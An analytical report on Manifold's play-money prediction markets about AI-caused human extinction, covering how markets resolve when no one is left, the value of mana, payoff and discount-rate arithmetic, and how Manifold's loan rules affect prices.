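# Play-money markets on AI-caused human extinction at Manifold

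## The markets and the platform they trade on

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet on future events with mana, a play currency that they can't turn into cash. Traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens, and a claim's current price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Most of the betting is on ordinary things such as elections, basketball, the Oscars, or whether a particular user will finish *War and Peace* this year. Since at least about 2023, users have also bet on whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity, with deadlines from 2030 to 3000.

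If humans go extinct, neither the traders who bet on it nor the person responsible for resolving the market will be alive to collect winnings or declare the outcome. How much this affects prices depends partly on what traders buy, who decides the outcome, how each creator has worded the event, and what mana can be used for.

### How a Manifold market works

In a yes-or-no market, a trader buys YES or NO shares. When the market resolves, meaning someone declares the answer, each share on the right side pays one mana (Ṁ1) and the rest pay nothing. Manifold displays the price of a YES share as a percentage chance, so in a market at 14%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.14 and a NO share about Ṁ0.86. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% expects to gain by buying YES at 14%, which pushes the price up, while one who thinks it is 5% buys NO and pushes the price down. Manifold argues in its FAQ that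 prices converge on the truth as more people trade, and that play money is enough because traders compete for prestige and a sense of progression.

Traders can sell their shares at the current price while the market is open. For a YES buyer in an extinction market, selling to someone more worried is almost the only way to profit. Users can also borrow mana against their open positions, which frees part of their stake long before the question resolves.

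Manifold first matches a bet with any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to buy at a stated price. A large NO order at 30% holds a market at 30% until YES buyers have used it up. Any remainder of the bet goes to the market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades from a pool of mana. The pool starts with the creator's fee for opening the question, and a bigger pool means it takes more mana to move the price.

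Users write the questions and decide how their own questions resolve. In its launch post, Manifold called this a "crazy new twist on prediction markets" and admitted that a creator could be dishonest or reach a verdict that traders dispute. Moderators overrule creators in exceptional cases. Besides YES and NO, a market can resolve N/A, which cancels it. Traders then get their stakes back and must return any profit they made by selling. Manifold reserves N/A for moderators and staff and warns creators in its FAQ not to count on it, but some of the extinction questions depend on it.

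### The extinction markets

James Dillard, a user whose other questions are mostly about basketball and elections, created "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" (the 2100 market). On 12 June 2026, a tracker of Manifold creators listed it at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million. That is about 21 times the volume of his next busiest question, on who would win the 2026 NBA championship.

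The tracker lists the volume as "$4.2M", which is misleading because the unit is mana. Manifold's pages use the Ṁ sign, as in the market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, which has a pool of Ṁ325 and a volume of Ṁ496. At 1,000 mana to the dollar, the rate Manifold set in 2024, the 2100 market's volume is worth $4,200, or roughly five dollars per trader. Volume also counts the same mana every time it changes hands, so it is a poor guide to how much people have at stake at any one moment.

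Martin Randall's market (the 2030 market) covers the same event with a much nearer deadline, as AI has to wipe out humanity before 2030. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a survey of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, put it at 5%. That figure dates from between September 2024 and March 2025, because the survey was written while Manifold still had a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The same survey gave 13% for a rival 2030 question by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI highly likely. Yudkowsky's question resolves N/A once 2027 arrives, before anyone can know the answer, so people who trade in it are betting on how the price will move in the meantime. On 27 September 2023 another user, Metastable, opened a side market on whether the price of the "AI doom market", probably Yudkowsky's, would be higher three years later.

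A user named Jack runs another 2030 market at Manifold, on human extinction from any cause. It was open by about 2023, since a commenter under it mentions the "next seven years", and Randall's was open by then too, since another commenter compares the two. The any-cause market stood lower than Randall's, which is inconsistent because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI and so must be at least as likely. The commenter who compared them was not surprised, and blamed the conjunction fallacy (people find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it) and the bad incentives of betting on extinction.

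Jack's market also has the most careful definition of the event. It resolves NO "if at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030", and Jack uses the definition of "human" from Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probabilities without betting. A human is a biological creature who descends, through live births, from people living around the year 2000, or who could have viable offspring with them. AIs, emulated minds and engineered beings of another species raised in artificial wombs do not count. The market resolves NO if there is one known survivor anywhere in the observable universe, even if everyone else has died.

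Other market creators define extinction differently. Isaac King's Manifold question, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct…*, is about a future poll on how much AI risk people should have seen in 2023. The risk is extinction, or some fate worse than extinction, caused by smarter-than-human AI before 2075. King counts as part of humanity any non-biological successors that people voluntarily turned into. If everyone alive chose to upload their minds to computers and gave up their bodies, humanity would be extinct by Jack's definition but would have survived by King's. Only 17 people had traded in King's market, and the difference has probably had no practical effect so far, but it is a reason not to treat two "extinction" prices as estimates of the same thing.

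Lars Doucet's market, "Will AI wipe out all biological life on Earth before 2100?", requires far more for a YES. On a plain reading, it would resolve NO if a colony of bacteria survived. Kendiukhov includes it in a list of related questions in *AI Doom Markets*, and has added several markets of his own on how an AI would kill everyone and which organisation would have built it. He notes that many of the listed markets are not liquid. The one on organisations had nine traders and Ṁ496 of volume.

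*Probability of AI-caused disaster* lists markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080 and 2150 alongside the 2100 market, all at 12% or 13% when its author checked. Nick Allen posted the same question for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, but few people traded in those markets. *scrooge mcduck's Shortform* gives "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" as a typical example of the many such markets on the site.

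### If no one is left to resolve them

A Manifold market stops trading on its closing date, but it pays out only when a person resolves it. If AI killed everyone in 2029 and the servers kept running, the 2030 market would close on schedule but never resolve, so YES holders would receive no payout and NO holders would lose nothing.

Creators have handled the YES resolution in different ways, few of them wholly serious. Jack's description explains when the market resolves NO but never mentions YES, which Randall called misleading. Jack answered that he certainly intended the market to resolve YES if no humans were alive, but could not promise that anyone would manage to resolve it. Randall pointed out that Jack could not guarantee a NO resolution either, since many things might happen before 2030. Jack conceded the point and said he had left YES out for the irony. He added that if every human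 had been uploaded, the market would resolve YES because no biological humans would remain, and the uploaded YES bettors would get their mana, assuming Manifold still existed.

The creator of Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* said the market will be cancelled (resolved N/A) if the world is "unambiguously dead". Under the current rules, only a moderator can do that, and the moderators would also be dead. When Randall asked King how his 2100 question should resolve if King had died by then, King answered that whoever is in charge would decide. The creator of another 2030 market, which Yudkowsky's death would cancel, named his own next of kin as the fallback and added that the market probably will not resolve if everyone dies. Jonathan Ray opened a market on this problem, titled "If AI wipes out humanity, will it resolve applicable markets correctly?"

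The 2100 market also has a more mundane difficulty, because its deadline is 73 years away. Dillard will probably not be there to resolve it even if humanity flourishes, and NO holders are relying on a company founded in 2021, or a successor, to pay them.

### What mana has been worth

All of these stakes are in mana, a currency whose value Manifold has changed more than once. In the early years, users could donate mana to charity but could not cash it out themselves. The rate was 100 mana to the dollar for both donations and purchases, according to a guide on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. New users started with 500 mana, enough for a $5 donation.

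In April 2024 Manifold announced that the rate would become 1,000 mana to the dollar. Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged readers to donate their mana before 1 May, while it was still worth ten times as much to charity. Manifold began its notice explaining the decision by admitting that the company "isn't working as a business". It wanted to offer cash prizes, which meant treating mana as a debt it might have to pay. Users had bought about $130,000 worth of mana in total, while Manifold was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant.

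Chen, who had just left the company, commented under Thunberg's post that Manifold had issued roughly $1.2 million worth of mana, much of it as bonuses and subsidies to attract users, and had $1.5 million in the bank. He called the new rate "a terrible solution" and was still trying to talk his co-founders out of it.

Manifold denied that this was a devaluation, arguing that anyone who cared about donations could make them at the old rate first. That was fair enough for idle balances, but a trader with mana invested in a market that closes in 2100 would have to sell before donating, possibly at a bad price. Manifold lent such users mana against their positions. One commenter described getting a loan for the whole amount he had invested, to donate at once and repay by 2 January 2025, on condition that he did not sell his large positions before May. The loans were generous to those who heard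 of them, since they donated at the old rate and owed the same amount of mana at the new one.

Manifold offered cash prizes through a second currency, sweepcash, from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. Winners could withdraw sweepcash as money, but Manifold told visitors they could not do this with mana. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, every market ran on mana by default, and selected ones also had a sweepcash version on the same page, with the same question and description. To take part in the sweepcash markets, players had to be in the United States and prove their identity.

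Manifold ended real-money betting in stages. On 1 March 2025, existing cash markets were still open but no new cash was coming in. Traders in a Manifold market on which days real-money betting would be possible disagreed about whether that day counted, and one suggested cancelling the answer for it. In a letter to investors, under the heading "Mana forever!", Manifold explained that sweepstakes had been a legally tested way around federal rules against betting on elections and sports, and that regulation and competition had since changed.

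Manifold promised in 2024 never to change the rate again, because it had done so only to make cash payouts possible. The payouts lasted about half a year, so the 14% on the 2100 market in June 2026 is a price in mana alone. A newcomer who wants to bet against it starts with Ṁ1,000 for free, worth a dollar at the 2024 rate. They can buy more mana but cannot exchange any of it for cash.

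## What a trader gains or loses in each outcome

Nobody would be left after human extinction to resolve a market YES, so only NO holders can win mana by waiting for the outcome. The table shows what a trader gains or loses on one share in each outcome, based on the 14% probability in Manifold's 2100 market on 12 June 2026.

| | Humanity survives to 2100 | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
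| YES share, bought for Ṁ0.14 | Pays nothing, a loss of Ṁ0.14 | Worth Ṁ1 on paper, with nobody left to pay or collect it |
| NO share, bought for Ṁ0.86 | Pays Ṁ1, a gain of Ṁ0.14 | Worth nothing, with nobody left to miss the Ṁ0.86 |

Dead traders can't use mana, so a trader who cares only about mana can ignore the right-hand column. In the left-hand column NO always wins, so for this trader a NO share is like a savings bond that costs Ṁ0.86 today and pays Ṁ1 in 2100.

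The LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* makes the same point about betting sites in general. Anyone can buy NO on extinction for "a guaranteed profit", and the post suggests that this is largely why the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi don't offer such markets. It uses a die to show that the right price for a contract is the chance of winning given that the bet still stands. A contract that pays $1 on a roll of 4, 5 or 6 is worth $0.50. If a roll of 1 cancels the bet and returns the stake, only five rolls count and the buyer wins on three of them, so the contract is worth $0.60.

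The post applies this rule to events that make extinction more or less likely, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If a trader applies it to extinction itself, NO is worth the full Ṁ1 and YES is worth nothing, however dangerous the trader thinks AI is, because the chance that humanity survives, given that it survives, is 100%.

But nobody was paying Ṁ1 for NO in June 2026. One reason is that bettors lose the use of their money until the market resolves, which the post acknowledges as a flaw in the model. The post suggests betting with borrowed money, which Manifold's loans partly allow.

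### When NO is worth buying

How much the wait matters depends on the deadline and on what else the trader could do with the mana. The break-even price below is this report's own calculation. It assumes that the trader cares only about mana, cannot borrow and will hold the share until the market resolves.

Call the YES price p, so that a NO share costs 1 − p. Call the number of years left T, and the trader's discount rate r. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the trader values future mana less than present mana, and a natural choice for it is the return available in other markets. Someone who puts 1 − p into those other markets will have (1 − p)(1 + r)^T by the deadline, while a NO share will pay 1. NO is the better choice only if

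1 > (1 − p)(1 + r)^T

which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

A trader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% has the same break-even price as one who puts it at 90%. If a trader puts the risk at q, both choices are worth something only if people survive, which has probability 1 − q. That factor multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels.

| Discount rate | Break-even price, 2030 market | Break-even price, 2100 market |
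|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% | 52% |
| 5% | 14% | 97% |
| 10% | 25% | 99.9% |

These figures are for early December 2026, with about three years left in the 2030 market and 73 in the 2100 market. (That 14% turns up in both columns, and as the June price of the 2100 market, is a coincidence in the case of the 2030 market.)

At a discount rate of 5%, a mana-only trader would buy NO in the 2100 market only if the price of YES were above 97%. Buying NO at the June price of 14% would earn about 0.2% a year, and if the price stayed there, this trader should wait until late 2096 to buy. They wouldn't buy YES either, since it pays nothing in any future they care about. They have no reason to trade at any price between zero and 97%, so the payoffs alone leave the market's price almost undetermined. scrooge mcduck made the same complaint about Manifold's extinction markets, saying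 that even NO is unappealing because traders "can get higher annualized returns elsewhere".

The price in the 2030 market is more constrained. At 5% a year, traders who care only about mana have a reason to buy NO whenever the price is above 14%. If they have enough mana, their buying roughly caps the price at that level. The cap falls to about 5% with one year left and 2.4% with six months left.

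Yudkowsky has made a real-money bet that works much the same way. Caplan (2017), an economist who finds the fear of AI doom fanciful, paid him $100 in January 2017. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan described this as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Paying $100 for a promise of $200 is like buying NO at 50%, which by the formula above is the break-even price for a 13-year market at 5.5%. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

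Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky differs from a Manifold market in who gets the money first. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, summed up the design as "The optimist prepays the pessimist". Yudkowsky has had $100 to spend since 2017, so he gains something even if he is right. On Manifold both sides pay when they buy, and a pessimist who turns out to be right gets nothing. The post also announces a second bet on the same terms, $250 now against $500 in 2030. Because this bet has less than four years to run, the pessimist is in effect borrowing at a real rate of at least about 19% a year.

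Caplan would have given Yudkowsky the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect his winnings however it ended. That helps explain why Jack's market on extinction from any cause, which also covers extinction by AI, could be priced below Randall's market on extinction by AI alone. Normally a trader could profit from this contradiction by buying YES in the lower-priced market and NO in the higher-priced one. Here the YES shares can never pay, so the trader would do better to buy only the NO shares, which does nothing to raise the any-cause price.

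### Two complications

The formula assumes that NO holders will get paid if humanity survives. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the 2017 bet, thought that its value depended most on whether both parties or their estates would remember to settle it. The same doubt applies to Manifold, a website that would have to last until 2100. Even a trader who values mana in 73 years as much as mana now should buy NO at 14% only if they are more than 86% sure that Manifold or a successor will pay.

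The other complication is that beliefs about extinction cancel out only if the trader would otherwise save the mana. Suppose they would spend it this week on opening new questions, and enjoy that whether or not the world ends later. Extinction then makes NO less attractive without affecting the alternative, and NO is worth buying only if

p > 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

At a 5% discount rate, putting the risk by 2030 at 20% rather than zero raises a trader's break-even price in the 2030 market from 14% to 31%. In the 2100 market, the same 20% risk raises it only from 97% to 98%, because discounting over the longer wait already removes nearly all of NO's value. With no discounting, the condition becomes p > q, the ordinary rule for buying NO in any market.

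A pessimist's refusal to buy NO can reflect a real belief, but other people can't easily infer that belief from it. *Bets on an Extreme Future* makes this point with pensions. A 20-year-old who thinks the economy as we know it will end in 2040 won't save for retirement, but most people who don't save fail to do so because they don't plan ahead. On Manifold too, traders who expect extinction and traders who are merely impatient both avoid buying NO.

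### Why anyone buys YES

YES buyers have kept these markets well above zero, so some of them must want something other than a payout when the market resolves. The most ordinary motive is to resell the shares at a higher price. Someone who buys 1,000 YES shares at 14% pays about Ṁ140, ignoring the effect of the purchase on the price. If the price rises to 20%, they can sell for Ṁ200. They can also get out by buying NO, because one YES share and one NO share cancel to give one mana, as Manifold's *Market details* explains. Manifold warns in its FAQ that selling always brings in less than waiting for a correct resolution. The opposite is true for YES holders in an extinction market, because waiting is the only strategy sure to bring them nothing.

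At a discount rate of 5%, a trader who buys YES at 14% needs the price to reach about 18% in five years to break even on resale. The next buyer needs someone to pay still more, and whoever holds the shares at the deadline loses their whole stake if humanity has survived. In a market that closes in 2100, today's traders can reasonably expect to sell long before the deadline, but in the 2030 market they have three years to find a buyer, who will have even less time to resell.

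NO holders can resell too. If the 2100 price fell from 14% to 10%, a NO share would rise from Ṁ0.86 to Ṁ0.90, a gain of nearly 5%, or more than two decades' worth of the return from holding. So a trader who cares only about mana can have a reason to bet on either side, based on a guess about what other traders will do.

The best time for a YES holder to sell would be during a disaster that looked likely to cause human extinction. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses*, a post about using prediction markets to make policy, notes that many of these disasters, such as a nuclear winter, would take time to kill everyone. YES holders could then sell as the price rose, provided that Manifold was still running and anyone still wanted mana. Some people who worry about AI expect extinction to happen too fast for that. scrooge mcduck, who doubts them, describes their scenario as more than eight billion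 people falling dead in the same second.

Other YES buyers may want to state what they believe, which is cheap because Ṁ100 is worth ten cents at the 2024 rate. They may also want to draw attention to the danger, since anyone who visits the page sees the percentage. This second motive is more likely to make the price inaccurate, because someone trying to raise the alarm has a reason to push it above their own estimate.

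Concern about extinction can also be a reason to be accurate. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to our survival* argues that people have "a very strong incentive to provide accurate information" if it may help prevent the destruction of everything they value. This incentive is plausible for a trader who thinks somebody will act on the price. It applies equally to optimists and pessimists, but it gives nobody a reason to risk more mana than it takes to make the point.

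Even a bet with real money can leave the bettor's beliefs unclear. Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two multi-thousand-dollar bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked to bet that AI would destroy the world, hoping to take advantage of Caplan's winning record. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, but added that surviving to 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

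YES could still pay in unusual cases, such as Jack's example in which the human race has uploaded itself and still has Manifold accounts. These cases cannot justify much of the price for anyone who discounts at 5%, because even a guaranteed Ṁ1 in 2100 is then worth less than Ṁ0.03 today. The shares would be worth more if the uploading happened much sooner and someone resolved the market straight away, but a buyer at 14% would have to think that outcome fairly likely.

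### What people think the price measures

In mid-2023 a reader objected to a market that Manifold's David Chee had used as an example. The market, probably Randall's, was on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. The reader wrote that if YES "can't make money in either outcome", the price cannot reflect probabilities faithfully.

Chee conceded that markets on existential risk "aren't nearly as reliable as other markets", and that he should perhaps have been more careful in using one. He still thought this one represented Manifold users' beliefs reasonably well, because people were buying on both sides and the price seemed fairly stable at 25% without huge limit orders holding it there. He did worry about one user's large YES position. He argued that with play money, people can care more about being truthful than about making a profit, and that such a market "would obviously never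 work" with real money.

Jack's comments under his any-cause market on Manifold offer some support for this. When another user questioned the price, which was then 14%, probably in 2023, Jack defended it as a forecast. He multiplied together five estimates from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of weak artificial general intelligence by the start of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
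- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe big enough to kill a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
- a 40% chance that such a collapse ends in extinction

The result was 3.6%, and he thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. He told readers not to take the number too seriously and noted that Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction by 2100 was only 1.4%. He was arguing about how likely extinction was, not about how to make mana from it.

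The stability that Chee mentioned is weaker evidence. With six and a half years left, the break-even price at a 5% discount rate was about 27%, and NO at 25% returned about 4.5% a year. A steady price of 25% could have come from users who believed the risk was 25%, or from more pessimistic users whose YES purchases were offset by mana-only traders buying NO near their break-even price. The arithmetic can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because 5% is only an illustrative rate.

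The opposing view is that these prices must be too low, because buying NO guarantees a profit and buying YES guarantees a loss. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* predicts that once traders understand this, markets will systematically underestimate events linked to extinction. This is a good argument when the deadline is close. Even if every other trader sincerely believed the risk of extinction by 2030 was 50%, well-funded traders who care only about mana and have a discount rate of 5% could still hold the 2030 market near 14%.

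The sure profit from buying NO puts little downward pressure on the price in the 2100 market, because few people will lock up mana for 73 years to earn 0.2% a year. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and sees YES at 14% would buy NO if the market closed next week, for an expected gain of about 15%. In the 2100 market, they have to wait until the next century for that gain or hope that other traders push the price down sooner. The June price could therefore stay far above what most users believe.

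Even in the 2030 market, the sure profit doesn't obviously explain a low price. Randall's market stood at 5% at some point between September 2024 and March 2025, when the break-even price at a 5% discount rate was between 21% and 23%. Anyone who bought NO at 5% and held it until the deadline would earn only about 1% a year. Buyers may have had very low discount rates, perhaps because of loans, or planned to resell, or thought 5% was already too high.

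A commenter under Kendiukhov's list of doom markets suggested a third interpretation, that many of them "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls" because traders can't benefit from a YES resolution. The commenter found these polls interesting but would interpret them with care. scrooge mcduck likewise wrote that the prices "trade more like opinion polls". This interpretation fits the 2100 market's payoffs best, since they leave the price to be set mostly by people who want to express an opinion. The description is imperfect, though, because traders who plan to resell are betting on other people's opinions and needn't express their own.

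The market is also an unusual poll because one answer costs more than the other. Buying a given number of YES shares from the market maker raises the price about as much as buying the same number of NO shares lowers it. But at 14%, a NO share costs about six times as much as a YES share, so an optimist has to spend about six times as much mana as a pessimist to move the price by one point. If humanity survives, the optimist gets their stake back and the pessimist loses theirs.

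Prediction markets are supposed to improve as bad forecasters lose their stakes to good ones, but *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that markets can do little to correct beliefs about extinction. If humanity is alive on 1 January 2030, Randall's market will pay the NO holders and leave the YES holders with nothing, whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in two. The optimists will then have more mana to bet with, and so more influence on prices, in the markets that close later.

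## How Manifold's loans change the bet

Buying NO in an extinction market looks like a poor investment mainly because it ties up the buyer's mana until the market resolves. For most of its history, however, Manifold has gradually lent traders their stakes back without interest. Traders who can borrow this way give up much less when they bet in a market that resolves in 2100. But the loan rules have changed several times, and their limits matter most for long-dated bets.

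### The rules since 2022

By 9 May 2022, Manifold was experimenting with loans for placing bets, as Congdon (2022) noted in *Manifold Markets*. According to an early version of Manifold's FAQ, from the years when users could donate mana at 100 to the dollar, Manifold lent each user 2% of the mana they had in open bets every night, not counting what it had already lent them. Someone who bet Ṁ1,000 got Ṁ20 the next day, then 2% of the remaining Ṁ980, and so on. At that rate, half the stake comes back in about five weeks and nearly all of it within a year. Manifold collected the debt when the user sold the shares or the market resolved. The loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on markets that would take months or years to resolve.

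The daily loan percentage has varied. A commenter on a user's post of 6 January 2026, *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it*, remembered a rate of 4% "a long time ago" and had noticed a recent cut from 1.5% to 1%.

Manifold stopped the daily loans in its 2024 overhaul, when it was preparing to offer cash prizes. It probably did so because, once mana could be turned into cash, a free loan to someone who then abandoned their account would cost the company real money.

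The loans were back by about mid-2025, soon after the cash prizes ended. AnonUser, a heavy trader who had kept records since around then, took a loan every day and usually owed about 125% of their net worth.

In early January 2026 Manifold replaced the free loans with margin loans, which users could take on demand at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11% a year. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a notice dated 10 January that the company kept editing, users could at first borrow up to half their net worth in total, and no more than 5% of it against any one market. Manifold also began paying 5% annual interest on open positions. After complaints, it brought back the free daily loans at 1%, raised the total limit to 100% of net worth and stopped paying interest on positions. It charged no interest on loans from before the change.

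By about 20 January, users needed a paid subscription to take out margin loans. The cheapest subscription cost Ṁ500 a month. AnonUser had almost no mana left to spend, so they couldn't subscribe until another user gave them the Ṁ500.

By April 2026, according to Manifold's FAQ, free daily loans were 1% to 3% of the value of a user's positions, depending on their subscription, until the loan on a position equalled what they had paid for it. Manifold now set the limits as a share of equity (the value of a user's positions minus their loans). Users without a subscription could owe up to 100% of their equity, and those with the most expensive subscription up to 300%. The limit of 5% per market remained.

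Manifold lends only against markets that are publicly listed, ranked and at least a day old, and that have more than ten traders. The 2100 market easily has enough traders, but Kendiukhov's market on which organisation would be responsible did not. Ranked markets count towards Manifold's competitive leagues, and one user understood that questions which aren't real predictions don't qualify. If Manifold decided that an extinction market wasn't a real prediction, nobody could take out new loans against it.

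### What a loan does for a NO buyer

Suppose Manifold lends back a fraction f of the stake at once, without interest, and collects it when the market resolves. Write d for 1/(1 + r)^T, the present value of one mana at the deadline to a trader with discount rate r and T years to wait. If a NO share costs c, the buyer is out of pocket by (1 − f)c today and receives 1 − fc at the deadline. For a trader who cares only about mana, the purchase is worthwhile if

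d(1 − fc) > (1 − f)c

which rearranges to

c < d/(1 − f + d·f)

The break-even YES price is one minus that figure. The table gives it for a discount rate of 5% in early December 2026.

| Share of the stake lent back at once | Break-even price, 2030 market | Break-even price, 2100 market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 97% |
| Half | 7.5% | 94% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 26% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

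A loan of half the stake nearly halves the break-even price in the 2030 market but hardly changes it in the 2100 market, because the buyer's own half could grow about 35-fold elsewhere in 73 years. The loan would have to cover about 99.5% of the stake for NO to be worth buying in the 2100 market at the June price of 14%.

Manifold gives traders a daily interest-free loan of 1% of a position's cost. If the price doesn't move, the loans return the whole cost in 100 days, so the buyer does without each mana for an average of about 50 days instead of 73 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the loans lower the break-even price for buying NO to about 19% in the 2100 market and below 1% in the 2030 market. At a discount rate of 4%, a trader would want to buy NO in the 2100 market at 14%.

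These figures apply only to users who haven't reached their borrowing limit. A user with Ṁ100,000 of equity can borrow at most Ṁ5,000 against one market, enough to cover about 5,800 NO shares at a YES price of 14%. Any further mana they put into the same market stays locked up until they sell or the market resolves.

The limit on total borrowing is a bigger obstacle. A user who reaches it can't borrow more until some of their loans are repaid, and a loan against a 2100 position could take up part of their allowance for the rest of the century. Irigi, a commenter under Manifold's January notice, argued that a total limit pushes people into short-term markets, where they realise their profits faster. For a trader constrained by the limit, an interest-free loan still has an opportunity cost, and the break-even price in the 2100 market lies somewhere between 19% and 97%.

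A discount rate of 5% is also low for an active trader. AnonUser had been making about Ṁ4,000 a month on a net worth of roughly Ṁ121,000, a return of more than 3%. A trader who expects to keep earning that return should buy NO in the 2030 market only when its probability is above about 70% without loans, or about 15% with the free loans.

Margin loans are little help to people betting NO. Someone who borrowed the whole price of a NO share at 0.03% a day and held it until 2030 would profit only if the YES price was above about 25% when they bought it, even if the interest didn't compound.

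### What it does for a YES buyer

Loans also make YES cheaper to hold. A trader who buys 1,000 YES shares in the 2100 market at 14% pays about Ṁ140, and after 100 days of free loans has all of it back to spend. If humanity reaches 2100, the shares are worth nothing and Manifold deducts the Ṁ140 from the trader's balance. The loss is the same size as it would be without loans, but it comes 73 years later. At a discount rate of 5%, the delay reduces its present cost from Ṁ140 to about Ṁ5. The same purchase in the 2030 market would still have a present cost of about Ṁ120, because the debt is due in three years.

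The 5% limit per market also favours YES buyers, because it applies to mana rather than shares. At 14%, the Ṁ5,000 loan covers about 5,800 NO shares or more than 35,000 YES shares, ignoring the effect of the purchase on the price. Loans give patient traders a better reason to buy NO, but they also let worried traders state their opinion by buying YES almost for free, so they may not lower the price of the 2100 market.

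No loan can make a YES share pay out. Martin Randall made an argument in about 2023 that might seem to get round this. He was defending a different market, due to resolve in 2030 on Eliezer Yudkowsky's judgement, against the objection that the possible end of the world would distort its price. He replied that most people don't expect the world to end before 2030 and would bet as normal. He added that anyone who somehow knew it would end could bet freely in markets that resolve after 2030, because Manifold would lend them their stakes back and they would never have to repay.

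This is a reasonable answer for the market Randall was defending. Extinction would only prevent that bet from being settled, so the worry is that pessimists won't tie up mana they expect never to get back. Loans largely remove that worry, so pessimists can bet on whichever answer they think is right.

Loans can offset the cost of a YES share in an extinction market, but they give no reason to buy one. A trader who is certain of extinction can buy YES, borrow the stake back and die without repaying it, but could do the same with NO shares or a bet on an election in 2040. In each case, the loan only gives traders back the use of their own mana. Yudkowsky did better in his bet with Caplan because he received $100 of Caplan's money in advance.

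Manifold's free loans once had a similar effect. In January 2026 Manifold confirmed that it based them on a position's current value, not on what the user had paid. If the YES price doubled, a holder could eventually borrow more than their original stake and come out ahead in mana before the end of the world. A later rule prevents this by limiting free loans to the purchase price. The rule doesn't mention margin loans, so a subscriber may still be able to do it, and someone who expects extinction soon has little reason to mind the interest.

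Borrowing is riskier for a YES holder who turns out to be wrong. If the price falls from 14% to 10% after they have borrowed the full Ṁ140, selling the shares brings in about Ṁ100 and leaves them about Ṁ40 short. One user reported that Manifold was still giving out new loans every day on several positions in this state.

### Whether loans make long-dated prices more accurate

Manifold's users disagree about whether loans correct the prices of long-dated markets or just hide their flaws. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments*, a post of 7 January 2026 that uses "margin loans" to mean the old daily ones, gives the main argument for them. Under that system, how long a trader's mana was locked up depended on how fast the loans came in, not on how long the market ran. AhronMaline also saw the slowness of the old loans as an advantage. Traders could build up borrowed mana only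 by holding a position for a long time, and they lost it when the market resolved, so long markets were the best place to put it. That advantage disappeared once anyone could borrow on demand.

AnonUser's records suggest that the loans affected what people were willing to trade. When the free loans stopped in January 2026, AnonUser raised their minimum edge for a bet from 1.8% to 4%. They complained that they had seen a return of more than 5% in a three-year market but had no mana to bet on it.

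The opposing view is that loans let people take positions they can't afford, so a price may depend on debts that nobody will repay. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a user who noticed that Manifold's prices rarely got close to 100%, even for sure things. He learned why when he borrowed a great deal of mana from other users and from Manifold, and lost it betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to clear the debt by getting the Canadian election market resolved wrongly, and ended up owing about five million mana.

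His mistakes came to light because elections have results. A trader who borrows too much to buy YES in the 2100 market could stay in debt for decades before the market resolved NO. Borrowers could also avoid repaying even if humanity survives. *Manifold markets isn't very good*, a critical post from 2024, complained that people could gamble their way into debt, abandon the account and start another. The post also said that loans had plausibly improved Manifold's long-range accuracy, but that nobody had demonstrated it.

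Manifold hasn't published a demonstration since, as far as the January 2026 discussion shows. SG announced the changes for the company. When a user asked for evidence that long-term markets were inaccurate enough to need fixing, SG replied, "things can always be better!"

The extinction markets offer a little evidence on whether locked-up capital keeps prices high. About a year before *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), an essay by an adviser to a rival play-money site, a Manifold market had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%. The essay attributes that price to locked-up capital. But Manifold was offering free loans in 2023. Assuming a discount rate of 5%, loans of 2% a day would have reduced the break-even price in Randall's market that summer from about 27% to about 1%. Yet Chee reported that the price, probably in that market, was steady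 at 25%.

Traders who cared only about mana therefore had a reason to keep buying NO even when the market probability was far below 25%, unless they had already borrowed all they could or had much better uses for their mana. Their impatience alone does not convincingly explain a price that high. Some people must have wanted to hold YES, and loans made that cheaper.

### Paying interest instead

Other prediction markets deal with long waits by paying interest. Traders in a small 2024 Manifold market put the chance that Manifold would pay interest on shares at 13%. The user brod argued for it in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, published a few days before Manifold tried paying interest.

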